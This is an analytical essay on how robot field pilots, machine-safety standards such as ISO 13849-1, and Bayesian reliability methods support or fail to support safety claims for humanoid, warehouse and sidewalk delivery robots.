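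Engineers can still learn a lot from fourteen failures. Particle News' *Xiaomi's humanoid robot completes 3-hour autonomous trial on auto line* lists four difficulties that the company named: lining nuts up with locating pins, variation in the grooves inside the nuts, an inconsistent grip, and magnetic forces. After four more months of work, the success rate reached 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The failure rate had fallen by four-fifths but was still twice the human rate. The robots succeeded 90% of the time at each of two new tasks, sorting console panels and folding parts bins, so robots that have mastered one task may still fail often when they start the next.

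Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that the company did not give the cycle time, the number of parts or the level of autonomy behind the newer figure. If the robots had slowed down or people had helped them more, the improvement would be smaller than it looks.

Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz has a similar gap. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the model of that name, which controls a robot's movements from images and language. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) describes how Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used it on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in a container in the order the line needed them. A companion model tracked the steps.

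The robot succeeded in 96% of tasks, but the companies did not disclose how many tasks it attempted or how long the trial lasted. The true rate could be as low as 80% if it succeeded 24 times out of 25, but would be between about 95% and 97% if it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000. Like Xiaomi's figure, this one measures output, so it doesn't distinguish a bracket left in the bin from one dropped on somebody's foot.

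### Delivery robots on pavements

City-run pilots have produced more public information about encounters with people. In 2021 Pittsburgh tested 34-pound robots from the start-up Kiwibot that travelled at walking pace. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed the pilot independently, in exchange for helping the city with data, and described it in *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023). Kiwibot used ten robots over six months, with at most three active at once. Residents ordered only nine deliveries, so the company added 1,400 simulated ones, in which the robots drove the route empty.

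By the end, there had been 17 recorded incidents involving third parties. Weinberg and colleagues describe 15 of them: seven people kicked a robot, three tipped one over or threw one into a skip, three vandalised one in other ways, one robot collided with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. Thirteen of these were attacks on the robots, which a test on an empty pavement could not have revealed.

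The researchers watched the robots for 25 hours and saw no collisions or near collisions, but they did see robots stuck on cracks, in a grate and behind a vacuum hose lying across the pavement. In one case, a woman pulled her two barking dogs away from a robot and stepped into the street, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. The robot had worked as intended, and its log would probably have shown an uneventful trip. This case is among the best evidence for the view that only work in the field reveals how robots fail, because the hazard came from the combination of robot, dogs, pedestrian and cyclist, and no test of the robot alone would have produced it.

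Pittsburgh was one of four places that took part in the Kiwibot trials. Knight Foundation's *New report outlines roadmap for cities to deploy autonomous delivery technology*, a summary by the organisation that paid for the trials, lists no reported pedestrian safety incidents in more than 3,000 completed trips. This is hard to reconcile with the collision at the café, unless a seated customer does not count as a pedestrian or the collision did not count as a safety incident. A city official who read only the summary would not have learned that a robot had hit somebody.

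The trials also showed where the robots could not work. Much of one Pittsburgh neighbourhood had pavements too broken or obstructed for them. *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) reports that in Detroit they struggled to cross wide streets before the lights changed. Pittsburgh's robots never went out in heavy rain or snow, and many routes followed wide or quiet pavements. Keeping the robots out of bad weather was meant to reduce problems and was a sensible way to protect the public, but it also reduced what the city could learn.

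| Pilot | Exposure disclosed | Performance disclosed | Safety events disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, offices and care home | 104 days, 116 km | Run lengths, causes of failure, recovery attempts | 325 recovery attempts after bumper contact (2015) |
| Figure at BMW | 1,250 hours, over 90,000 parts | Targets, but not results against them | None |
| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Three hours | 90.2% success | None among the reported figures |
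| Google DeepMind at Mercedes-Benz | None | 96% success | None among the reported figures |
| Kiwibot in Pittsburgh | 1,409 deliveries, nearly all simulated | Places and obstacles that stopped the robots | 17 incidents, including two collisions |

### What waiting might cost

Supporters of early deployment also argue that delay harms people. The best-known version of this argument comes from Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND study on test mileage, and her colleague David Groves. Their model compares American road deaths under two policies. One allows self-driving cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer.

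Leaving out changes in how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become, the core of the calculation is

lives saved per year = D × s × g

where D is the number of deaths that human drivers would cause, s is the share of miles that self-driving cars cover, and g is how much safer they are, as a fraction. Over 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 5% of miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. If they covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save over 26,000. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes decades later, when the cars are both common and very safe.

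RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures its researchers examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found no conditions under which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term, although in some cases the totals were comparable.

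Kalra and Groves acknowledged some of the limits. Kalra warned that a backlash against an early crash could stop the industry and cause more deaths than anything else, and she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

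Earlier adoption accounts for more of the difference between RAND's two scenarios than faster learning does. With early deployment, the cars become nearly perfect in 2035 instead of 2040, but drivers start switching to safer cars 20 years earlier. The earlier switch has this benefit only because human driving kills tens of thousands of people a year. Moving crates in a warehouse does not, so a warehouse operator cannot use RAND's numbers to justify a pilot. It would have to show which injuries its robots prevent, such as back strain from lifting.

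The model also does not support deploying machines whose safety is unknown. Its early policy starts with cars that are already 10% safer than human drivers, and the sceptics' arithmetic shows that a small pilot cannot establish that a car is that safe. Kalra acknowledged that researchers still needed a way to know, before widespread use, when cars had reached a given level of safety.

### Whether early deployment speeds improvement

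*The Enemy of Good* says that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but it considers such improvement implausible. The model cannot test this key assumption, because the user supplies the pace of improvement and the model calculates the resulting deaths (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*).

The robot pilots support part of the assumption. The STRANDS runs became much longer after a year of deployments, Figure redesigned a forearm, and Xiaomi reduced its robots' failure rate from 9.8% to 2%. But none of these projects had a comparison group, so nobody knows how much Xiaomi's robots would have improved in the same four months on a replica of the workstation. A robot's success rate at installing nuts may also have little to do with the chance that it injures somebody.

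The Mercedes-Benz trial is some evidence that robots can improve substantially before they reach the real site. 宋 reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of additional training had produced marked gains, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the actual production line. Cardenas has an interest in the result, and a parts bin is a much simpler setting than a street. If he is right, though, the production line mainly confirmed what the robot had already learned elsewhere.

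All these gains also came from small deployments. Two robots were enough to expose the problem with Figure's forearm, and STRANDS made its progress with a few dozen runs. These results support running pilots early, which is a more modest step than putting machines on general sale early. The common failure modes appear within the first few thousand hours, and each further step towards rarer ones takes about ten times as much exposure as the last. An operator that starts with ten robots, fixes what it finds and then moves to a hundred would learn most of what a fleet of 1,000 would reveal in its first few days, while exposing far fewer people to the most frequent faults. Wide deployment is mainly better for finding rare failures and those, like Coco's traffic jam, that need many robots at once.

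Learning also requires engineers to find and fix the cause of each failure, and this work does not speed up in proportion to the size of the fleet. If the fleet of 1,000 needed help as often as the robots in the example pilot, it would need almost 90 interventions a day. A small team might properly investigate 40 interventions in ten weeks, but not 90 a day. Past a certain size, adding robots could lead to more failures without teaching engineers much more.

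### People who did not agree to take part

The strongest objection to learning in the field is that people near the robots bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. In Pittsburgh, for example, Kiwibot simulated deliveries with empty robots to create more encounters with pedestrians, and many of the passers-by whom Weinberg and colleagues observed seemed to know nothing about the pilot. Each robot had a code on top that linked to an explanation on the city's website, but the researchers never saw anybody scan it. They were also concerned about wheelchair users, who had not opted in to sharing the pavement and whose way a stalled robot can block completely.

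One reply is that the objection depends on what the machine replaces. If a self-driving car is safer than the human driver it replaces, pedestrians face less risk, and few would have reason to refuse. A delivery robot may take a car off the road, but it also puts a new obstacle on the pavement, and the people who have to walk around it are often not the ones who ordered the food. In a warehouse, the operator can at least train the staff and tell them what the robots do, although an employee who dislikes the arrangement may find it hard to refuse.

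Adding up lives does not settle the matter either, because in RAND's scenarios most of the people saved by early deployment are saved decades later, while the people hurt by early models are hurt now. Societies accept many such trade-offs, including ordinary traffic, but they usually attach conditions such as insurance, compensation and a regulator who can stop the activity.

Another reply is that elected officials can consent on the public's behalf. Chicago's council approved its delivery pilot, which now has about 100 robots, and GRASP Lab notes that the programme cannot continue past May 2027 without further council action. This is a reasonable answer if officials and the public can see what is happening. City departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ, but residents are still asking for the safety data. By December 2025, Axios reported, over 2,350 people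 had signed a petition to pause the pilot until the city published its findings, and the organisers had collected over 350 incident reports. People who sign a petition are not a random sample, and the reports may include complaints that no engineer would call an incident. Even so, the reports far outnumber the handful of safety incidents that the companies reported for that year.

The pilot has meanwhile kept growing, and in December 2026 CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* described an extension to neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents. The case for learning from public pilots is reasonable for failures that are frequent and mild, such as a robot stuck on a kerb, because they will show up quickly and nobody is likely to be badly hurt. It is much weaker for a failure that could kill or maim the first time it occurs. The operator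 would probably not see that failure during a small pilot, and if it did, a bystander would already have been harmed.

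## The case that safety must be established before the pilot begins

Engineers have long known that some failures of industrial machinery could maim somebody the first time they occur, so they establish safety through design, analysis and tests before anybody works near the machine. The pilot then only checks the assumptions behind that work. On this view, an operator has started the pilot too early if it hopes to learn from its injury log whether its robots are safe.

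### From a list of hazards to a safety function

The designer begins by listing the hazards, the ways the machine could hurt somebody. In the example pilot, a robot's arm could strike a worker, or a crate could land on somebody's foot. The designer then reduces each risk in the order set out in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the standard for machine controls usually known as ISO 13849-1. Changes to the machine itself, such as weaker motors or lighter crates, come first, followed by fences and safety functions, and then warnings and instructions. The order makes sense because a robot too weak to injure anyone stays that way when a sensor breaks, whereas a warning sign protects only people who read it.

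Each safety function needs a precise specification. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, lists what it must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the required reaction, the time allowed, how often people are likely to trigger it and what the machine does if it loses power. For the example pilot, the specification might require the robot to be at a standstill within 1.5 seconds of a person coming within three metres. A person walking briskly at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time, which leaves 60 centimetres to spare if the robot was not moving towards them. Engineers can check the stopping time with a stopwatch before the first shift.

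### What a performance level claims

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e, by how often they fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when somebody needs it. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count as dangerous.

Performance level a allows almost one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives a range for level e of one per 100 million hours to one per 10 million. Level d is one step less strict, with a range of one per 10 million hours to one per million. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, says level d was the general requirement in the previous edition of the main standard for industrial robots. Designers choose the required level based on how badly the hazard could hurt somebody, how often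 people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way.

Engineers cannot confirm such a rating in a reasonable time by running the robots, because showing that a function meets level d would take 600 clean pilots, the same number needed to show an injury rate below one per million hours. They instead calculate the failure rate from what they know about the parts and how they fit together. A company with 100,000 relays that each work 4,000 hours a year accumulates 400 million hours of operating experience annually. That is far more than any robot pilot provides, but the relay data apply only if the robot uses the same relay under similar conditions.

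The arrangement of the parts, or architecture, can then make the whole function more reliable than any single part. In a two-channel design, two sets of sensors and electronics can each halt the robot. Both must fail before a person is unprotected, so the combined failure rate can be much lower than that of either channel. Automatic self-tests limit how long a broken channel can go unnoticed. Most of this benefit disappears if a single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, can disable both channels, so designers must also show that they have guarded against common causes. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report that supplements the standard, provides formulas for one- and two-channel designs, with and without self-tests.

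A performance level applies to a single function, not to the whole robot. An Omron manual for the LD series of wheeled robots, for example, requires level d for the emergency stop, detecting people by lidar (laser ranging) and limiting speed, but only level b for some lesser functions.

It is also not an injury rate, because a function can fail without hurting anyone if nobody comes near the robot before the fault is noticed. Suppose each robot in the example pilot tests its halt function at the start of every ten-hour shift. A fault that occurs at a random moment then lasts five hours on average before the next test. People entered the work area about once every 167 robot-hours, so the chance of somebody walking in during those five hours is about 3%.

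A level d rating mainly concerns faults in the equipment, so it does not show that a camera in perfect working order will recognise a person crouching behind a pallet. If a fault-free detector missed one person in 100, it would miss someone about every 16,700 hours at the example pilot's rate of entry. That is 60 times as often as level d allows for dangerous failures. To keep misses below one per million hours, the detector would have to miss fewer than one person in 6,000, and showing this would take about 18,000 entries without a miss.

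At 30 entries every ten weeks, a pilot would take about 115 years to collect 18,000. On a test site, engineers could send a dummy into a robot's path once a minute and finish in 300 hours. This is probably the best practical argument for establishing safety beforehand, since a test can create the dangerous situation as often as needed without putting anyone at risk. But 18,000 approaches by the same dummy are not 18,000 independent trials, and the tests would miss a situation, such as a person crouching behind a pallet, if no engineer thought to include it.

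### Robots that fall when they lose power

Most industrial robots reach a safe state when the safety function cuts the power, because brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. "They are balancing all the time — which means they could fall," says Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*. An earlier version of Agility's robot, Digit, was about 1.75 metres tall and weighed 65 kilograms, so it could hit anyone within about 1.75 metres as it fell.

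Agility Robotics discovered that a safety measure can itself cause falls. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over when communication between the two failed. Later versions have an onboard safety controller, which steps in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that this controller provides functions that meet level d.

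Digit also gained a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when somebody presses the emergency button, the motors stay powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. This is sensible for most emergencies, but it requires the battery, the leg motors and the balance software to keep working for another second or two, and one of them may be the reason for the stop. If a knee motor has failed, there may be no safe way to stop.

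Written standards do not yet fully address this problem. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. IBF Solutions reports that the new edition became a harmonised standard in the EU in September 2026, so the authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the second part also specifies many more safety functions than its predecessor. But ISO (2025) treats the robot in the first part as an incomplete machine, because many hazards depend on the tool and the task. It also excludes places open to the public and does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around.

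Existing standards did not cover balancing robots in industrial workplaces, according to a proposal for a new standard that the British trade association MTA circulated in 2025. ISO 10218 leaves out mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics* describes the standard's subject as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

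In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. In December 2026 Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* still described the standards for humanoids as under development. Analysts expected makers to ship more than 50,000 of these robots that year. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even after publication it would not apply to a humanoid in a shop.

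For now, a company that wants to establish a humanoid's safety before a pilot has to write part of the method itself. It can use ISO 13849-1 to rate the electronics that trigger a stop, but there is no agreement on how often a balancing robot may fall or what it should do when a person is standing where it would land.

### 65,000 hours behind barriers

So far, Agility has used physical barriers to keep staff away from every Digit robot it has deployed whenever the robot's movement could endanger them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robots work at nine customer sites and have run for more than 65,000 hours, 13 times as many as the example pilot.

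If nobody had been injured in those hours, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one per 21,700 hours of work behind barriers. This would be very little evidence about the safety of working beside people, because the barriers are there to keep the time a robot spends within reach of a person close to zero. Operators learn less about contact with people when the barriers work better, even in a long pilot.

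That missing evidence matters now because Agility plans to remove the barriers. It unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and intends to ship it in 2027. The company's goal is "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance. Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby and can then stop or sit down. It also signals visually and audibly when it is about to move. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes two further safety measures from a partner company, FORT Robotics. One is a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once, and the other gives the robot information about people beyond what its own sensors detect.

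A robot can reduce its risk of falling by sitting down, since it no longer has to balance once seated. But sitting down requires clear floor space and takes time. The longer it takes, the farther away the robot must detect people.

Other makers accept that some contact will happen. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, covers its Gene.01 humanoid in a skin that senses force, pressure and proximity, and uses separate control systems for safety. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News. A robot that may touch people needs limits on how hard it touches them. *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, lists work on such limits that began only in June 2025, to revise a 2016 document.

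Fenced pilots can still provide some of the evidence for removing the fence, such as how often the robots fall and how reliably they complete a controlled stop. Suppose two-legged robots fell five times in 5,000 hours. If a person would normally be within reach of a fall 1% of the time, a fall with somebody in reach should happen about once every 100,000 hours. That estimate assumes that falls are no more likely when people are around. It could easily understate the risk, because a robot that halts for people has to make more sudden stops when they are near, and sudden stops make it harder for the robot to keep its balance. Neither Agility Robotics nor Claims Journal gives the number of falls in Digit's 65,000 hours, which would be one of the most useful figures to publish.

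An operator could also run the new person detector on fenced robots without letting it control anything, and compare its output with a separate video record of people walking past. This would test whether the detector picks up real workers in real lighting, but not how people behave once the fences are gone, when they may walk closer, try to squeeze past or test whether the robot stops.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

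A conventional robot arm follows a programmed path, so a designer can work out everywhere it might reach and how fast it might move. Many newer robots use a learned policy, a trained model that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Nobody can list in advance everything such a policy might do, so critics of the machine-safety tradition argue that any list of hazards will be incomplete. The standards offer little help here; DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

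Defenders of the tradition reply that a safety function can stop a policy without any information about how the policy makes decisions. For example, it can cut the speed whenever a person is within three metres, regardless of why the policy commanded a higher speed. The function only has to be independent, so that a fault in the policy cannot disable it. The chip maker NVIDIA describes hardware like this, in which a small safety processor with its own power supply and clock is physically separate from the main AI computer and can send a stop signal.

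An independent halt function also reduces the problem of software updates, which in principle restart the count of safe hours. If engineers retrain the policy but leave the halt function alone, their evidence about the halt function remains valid. They still need to check that the new policy doesn't make the robot move faster or approach people more often than the halt function was designed for.

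This reply is convincing where engineers can express the danger as a distance, speed or force that a simple device can measure, but it is weaker for other kinds of harm. A robot could stack crates badly without breaking any speed or distance limit, and the stack could fall on somebody an hour later. On a pavement, stopping can itself be hazardous, as when a stalled delivery robot blocks a wheelchair user's way.

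The reply also assumes that the safety function is simpler and better understood than the policy, which is less true when detecting people requires AI. A laser scanner that halts a robot for any object in its path doesn't need to distinguish a person from a pillar. But a robot that has to behave differently towards people must make that distinction, usually with another learned model. Agility, for example, is building Digit 5's person detection on NVIDIA's platform.

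NVIDIA describes a design for driverless forklifts, which often stop needlessly inside lorry trailers because their sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. If cameras in the loading area detect no people, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's own safety function. A separate monitor switches it back on if it detects conditions unlike those the AI was trained on, such as a failed light or a blocked camera. The monitor is a sensible precaution, but if the AI fails to detect a worker in ordinary light, the monitor may detect nothing unusual and leave the forklift's protection off.

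Agility Robotics does not expect to settle every safety question before deployment. It names two principles for using AI in safety: measuring how well the models perform and how they fail, and monitoring them after deployment for conditions that nobody anticipated. Such monitoring is close to what supporters of field learning ask for. The remaining disagreement is about how much protection has to work before that learning starts.

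### Assumptions that a small pilot can test

Designers can bring this evidence together in a safety case. They start with an overall claim, for example that the ten robots are acceptably safe for moving crates in this warehouse with trained staff, and divide it into claims narrow enough to support with evidence. The claim that a robot will not strike somebody who walks in might rest on staged tests of the detector, measured stopping times and a performance level for the electronics. It will also rest on assumptions about the site, such as how often people enter and how fast they move. Laboratory tests cannot confirm these assumptions, so a pilot is most useful to the machine-safety tradition as a way to check them.

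Suppose the robots in the example pilot stopped for all 30 entries and nobody ran in. The table compares four assumptions with that record.

| Assumption in the safety case | Result in 5,000 robot-hours | Still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People enter no more than 10 times per 1,000 robot-hours | 30 entries | About 4 to 9 entries per 1,000 hours |
| The robots halt for everybody who enters | 30 halts out of 30 | Up to 9.5% of people missed |
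| Nobody enters at a run | 0 runners out of 30 | Up to 9.5% of entries at a run |
| The halt function fails dangerously less than once per million hours | 0 failures | Up to 600 failures per million hours |

The record supports only the first of these assumptions well. The range is narrow because entries are fairly common. Even if the entries were not independent, and the 30 were really 15 visits by two people each, the range would widen only to about 3 to 10 per 1,000 hours, which is still within the assumption. A single event in the pilot could refute any of the other three assumptions, but a clean record does little to confirm them.

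The rate of entry also affects the design. In one of the standard's architectures, a single channel performs the safety function and a separate device tests it. DGUV explains that the tests must run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the function, unless the test runs at the moment the function is triggered and still prevents the harm. At six entries per 1,000 hours, each robot would have to test itself every 100 minutes, or about every 70 minutes at the top of the range. If the designers had assumed one entry per 1,000 hours and scheduled a test every ten hours, the pilot would have exposed the mistake within weeks, probably before anyone was hurt.

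All this depends on an independent count of entries. If the log comes from the robots' own person detectors, it omits anyone they failed to see, and a record of 30 halts out of 30 is nearly meaningless. A door sensor or a fixed camera would provide a cheap independent count. The operator should also record why people went in. If many went in to free stuck robots, fixing a jammed gripper would reduce how often people depend on the halt function.

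The people who write a safety case also usually work for the company that wants approval, and they can argue only about hazards they have thought of. The log offers a partial check for hazards they missed. Before the first shift, the designers could list every kind of trouble they expect, then later compare the list with the 40 interventions. If several of the 12 one-off kinds were missing, that would be a good reason to doubt that the list is complete, even if none of those 12 could have hurt anybody.

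## The case that better methods can draw more from a small sample

An operator that has written a safety case knows a lot about its robots before the first shift, but the rule of three uses none of that knowledge. Some statisticians and roboticists think this wastes evidence. They have developed ways to combine a pilot's log with design evidence, staged tests and simulations, and to learn more from each trial. These methods all add assumptions, and a wrong assumption can make the robots look much safer than they are.

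### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with new data. The analyst first states how probable each possible injury rate is, which statisticians call the prior, and then adjusts those probabilities according to how well each rate predicts the log. Suppose that design work and tests have left an operator 90% confident that its robots injure somebody only once per million hours (a rate of ε). The other 10% is doubt that the rate is some higher value, λ. After T hours without an injury, the doubt is

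doubt = 0.1 × e^(−λT) / (0.1 × e^(−λT) + 0.9 × e^(−εT))

If there is initially a 10% chance that the robots' injury rate is one per 1,000 hours, the example pilot's 5,000 hours without an injury reduce that chance to below 0.1%, because robots that dangerous would almost certainly have hurt somebody in that time. If the 10% chance is instead of a rate of one injury per 100,000 hours, the pilot reduces it only to 9.6%, and that rate would still mean 40 injuries a year in the fleet of 1,000.

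Choosing the prior is the hard part, because few operators could justify a probability for every possible rate. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The analyst states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than ε. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and takes the least reassuring result.

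Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that when the claim is that the rate is below some bound, the worst prior puts all its probability on two rates. After a clean record, one is ε and the other is just above the bound. A much higher rate would damage the claim less, because the clean record would have nearly ruled it out.

For the example pilot, this method gives 95% confidence that the injury rate is below one per 6,650 hours, a bound four times better than the rule of three gives. But if the operator started with only 10% confidence in its robots, the bound would be one per 970 hours, which is worse than the rule of three gives. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, RAND's method requires 275 million miles without a death.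 The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million miles if the prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people is 90%, and 476 million miles if that prior confidence is 10%.

Better methods are more practical when the safety target is modest. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural sites, with a design goal of one failure per 10,000 miles. If assessors are already 90% confident that the vehicles meet that goal, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 miles. The rule of three would require about 3,000 miles.

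The result is reliable only if the 90% figure is well founded. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Balancing humanoids have almost no such history. An analyst must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the 90% is based on staged tests, for example, the analyst cannot also use those tests as new data in the calculation.

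### How much further operation a clean pilot supports

Operators often need to know whether the next few months will pass without an accident, and it is easier to support that claim than to show that the injury rate is very low. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) start from the probability that a system has no fault that could cause an accident. If that probability is 92%, a pilot without accidents gives 95% confidence that the system will then run without one for five times as many hours as the pilot lasted.

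For the example pilot, that means another 25,000 hours. Ten robots would take 50 weeks to work those hours, but 1,000 robots would take less than two and a half days. To have the same confidence over 100 times the pilot's hours, the operator would need a prior probability of 95%, so the pilot would add almost nothing to the operator's confidence.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about aircraft. Flight tests before certification might amount to only 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million. The paper argues that those tests need to justify only the first six months of operation, with a small number of aircraft. A clean record from those months then helps justify the next six with a larger fleet.

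The method can also help an operator plan how fast to expand, because a safety record justifies confidence over a shorter period when the fleet grows faster. Bishop and colleagues imagine five vehicles that run for two years without an accident. That record would justify confidence in another ten years of operation with the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if the operator adds ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year would keep the period above 15 months.

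But if the initial 92% is wrong, people near the robots are at risk until the operator discovers the error. Bishop and colleagues mention two expensively developed systems that failed badly. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### When cautious calculations are too optimistic

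A prior that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. After an injury, an analyst therefore can't keep using the prior that was the worst case for a clean record.

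Suppose the example pilot had one injury, and nobody thinks a rate below one per billion hours is feasible. The worst prior then puts the "safe" 90% at that minimum rate, where an injury is least likely. The upper bound on the injury rate becomes one per 320 hours, compared with one per 1,050 by the ordinary calculation. Strong prior confidence therefore helps an operator while its record is clean but can count heavily against it after a single injury.

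Missing details in the log can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. Whether the analyst could tell these types apart made no difference until a failure occurred. In one of its examples, after a single failure, an analyst who took the failure's type into account needed about 1,000 times as many further failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence as one who ignored the type. With weaker prior evidence, no number of failure-free decisions was enough.

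The analyst who knew less therefore reached the more optimistic conclusion while trying to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keeping the worst result. A warehouse operator can avoid the problem by recording whether each detector error stopped a robot when nobody was there or failed to stop it when somebody was.

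Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that one decision's outcome doesn't affect the next. When they allowed for some doubt about this, confidence rose at first as clean decisions accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero. An unsafe system would also produce a very long clean run if it stayed in easy conditions. In a warehouse, months of the same quiet night shift might produce such a run.

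Software updates raise another problem, because the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support their safety claim. If the analyst is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it must drive another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it must drive 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the analyst had a direct reason to think the old version was very safe and has only a comparison for the new one.

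A change of conditions similarly reduces how much earlier evidence counts. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) model a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario helped less.

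### Breaking an accident into measurable parts

Injuries are rare, but the steps that lead to them may be common enough to measure or stage. If the main hazard in the example pilot is that a robot strikes somebody it has failed to detect, then

injury rate ≤ rate at which people enter × chance that the detector misses them

The product is an upper limit because some of the people the detector misses would escape unhurt. The pilot recorded 30 entries, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8.6 per 1,000 hours. If engineers also stage 3,000 approaches on a test site and the detector misses none, the rule of three puts the chance of a miss at no more than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two upper limits gives about 9 injuries per million hours, compared with the pilot's direct bound of 600.

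Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, show how to combine the uncertainty in such estimates. Since either estimate could be wrong, the analyst adds their chances of error. In the example, these are 2.5% for the entry rate and 5% for the detector, so confidence in the product is at least 92.5%. At 95% confidence, the limit rises to between 10 and 11 injuries per million hours, still far below the direct bound.

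Their example is a car that must brake for objects on a straight road. If the car encounters fewer than one object per 100 km and misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them, it will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. This calculation also reduces the testing needed after an update. A company that changes the detector has to repeat the detector tests, but the count of objects on the road stays valid.

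Someone in dark clothes who is hard to see in one camera image will probably be hard to see in the next, so the images should not be treated as independent chances to detect that person. If a detector misses a person in one image out of ten, assuming independence would put the chance of missing them in ten images in a row at one in 10 billion. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume the worst case, in which the chance of missing an object in every image equals the chance of missing it in the image where it is easiest to detect. In this example, that chance is one in ten.

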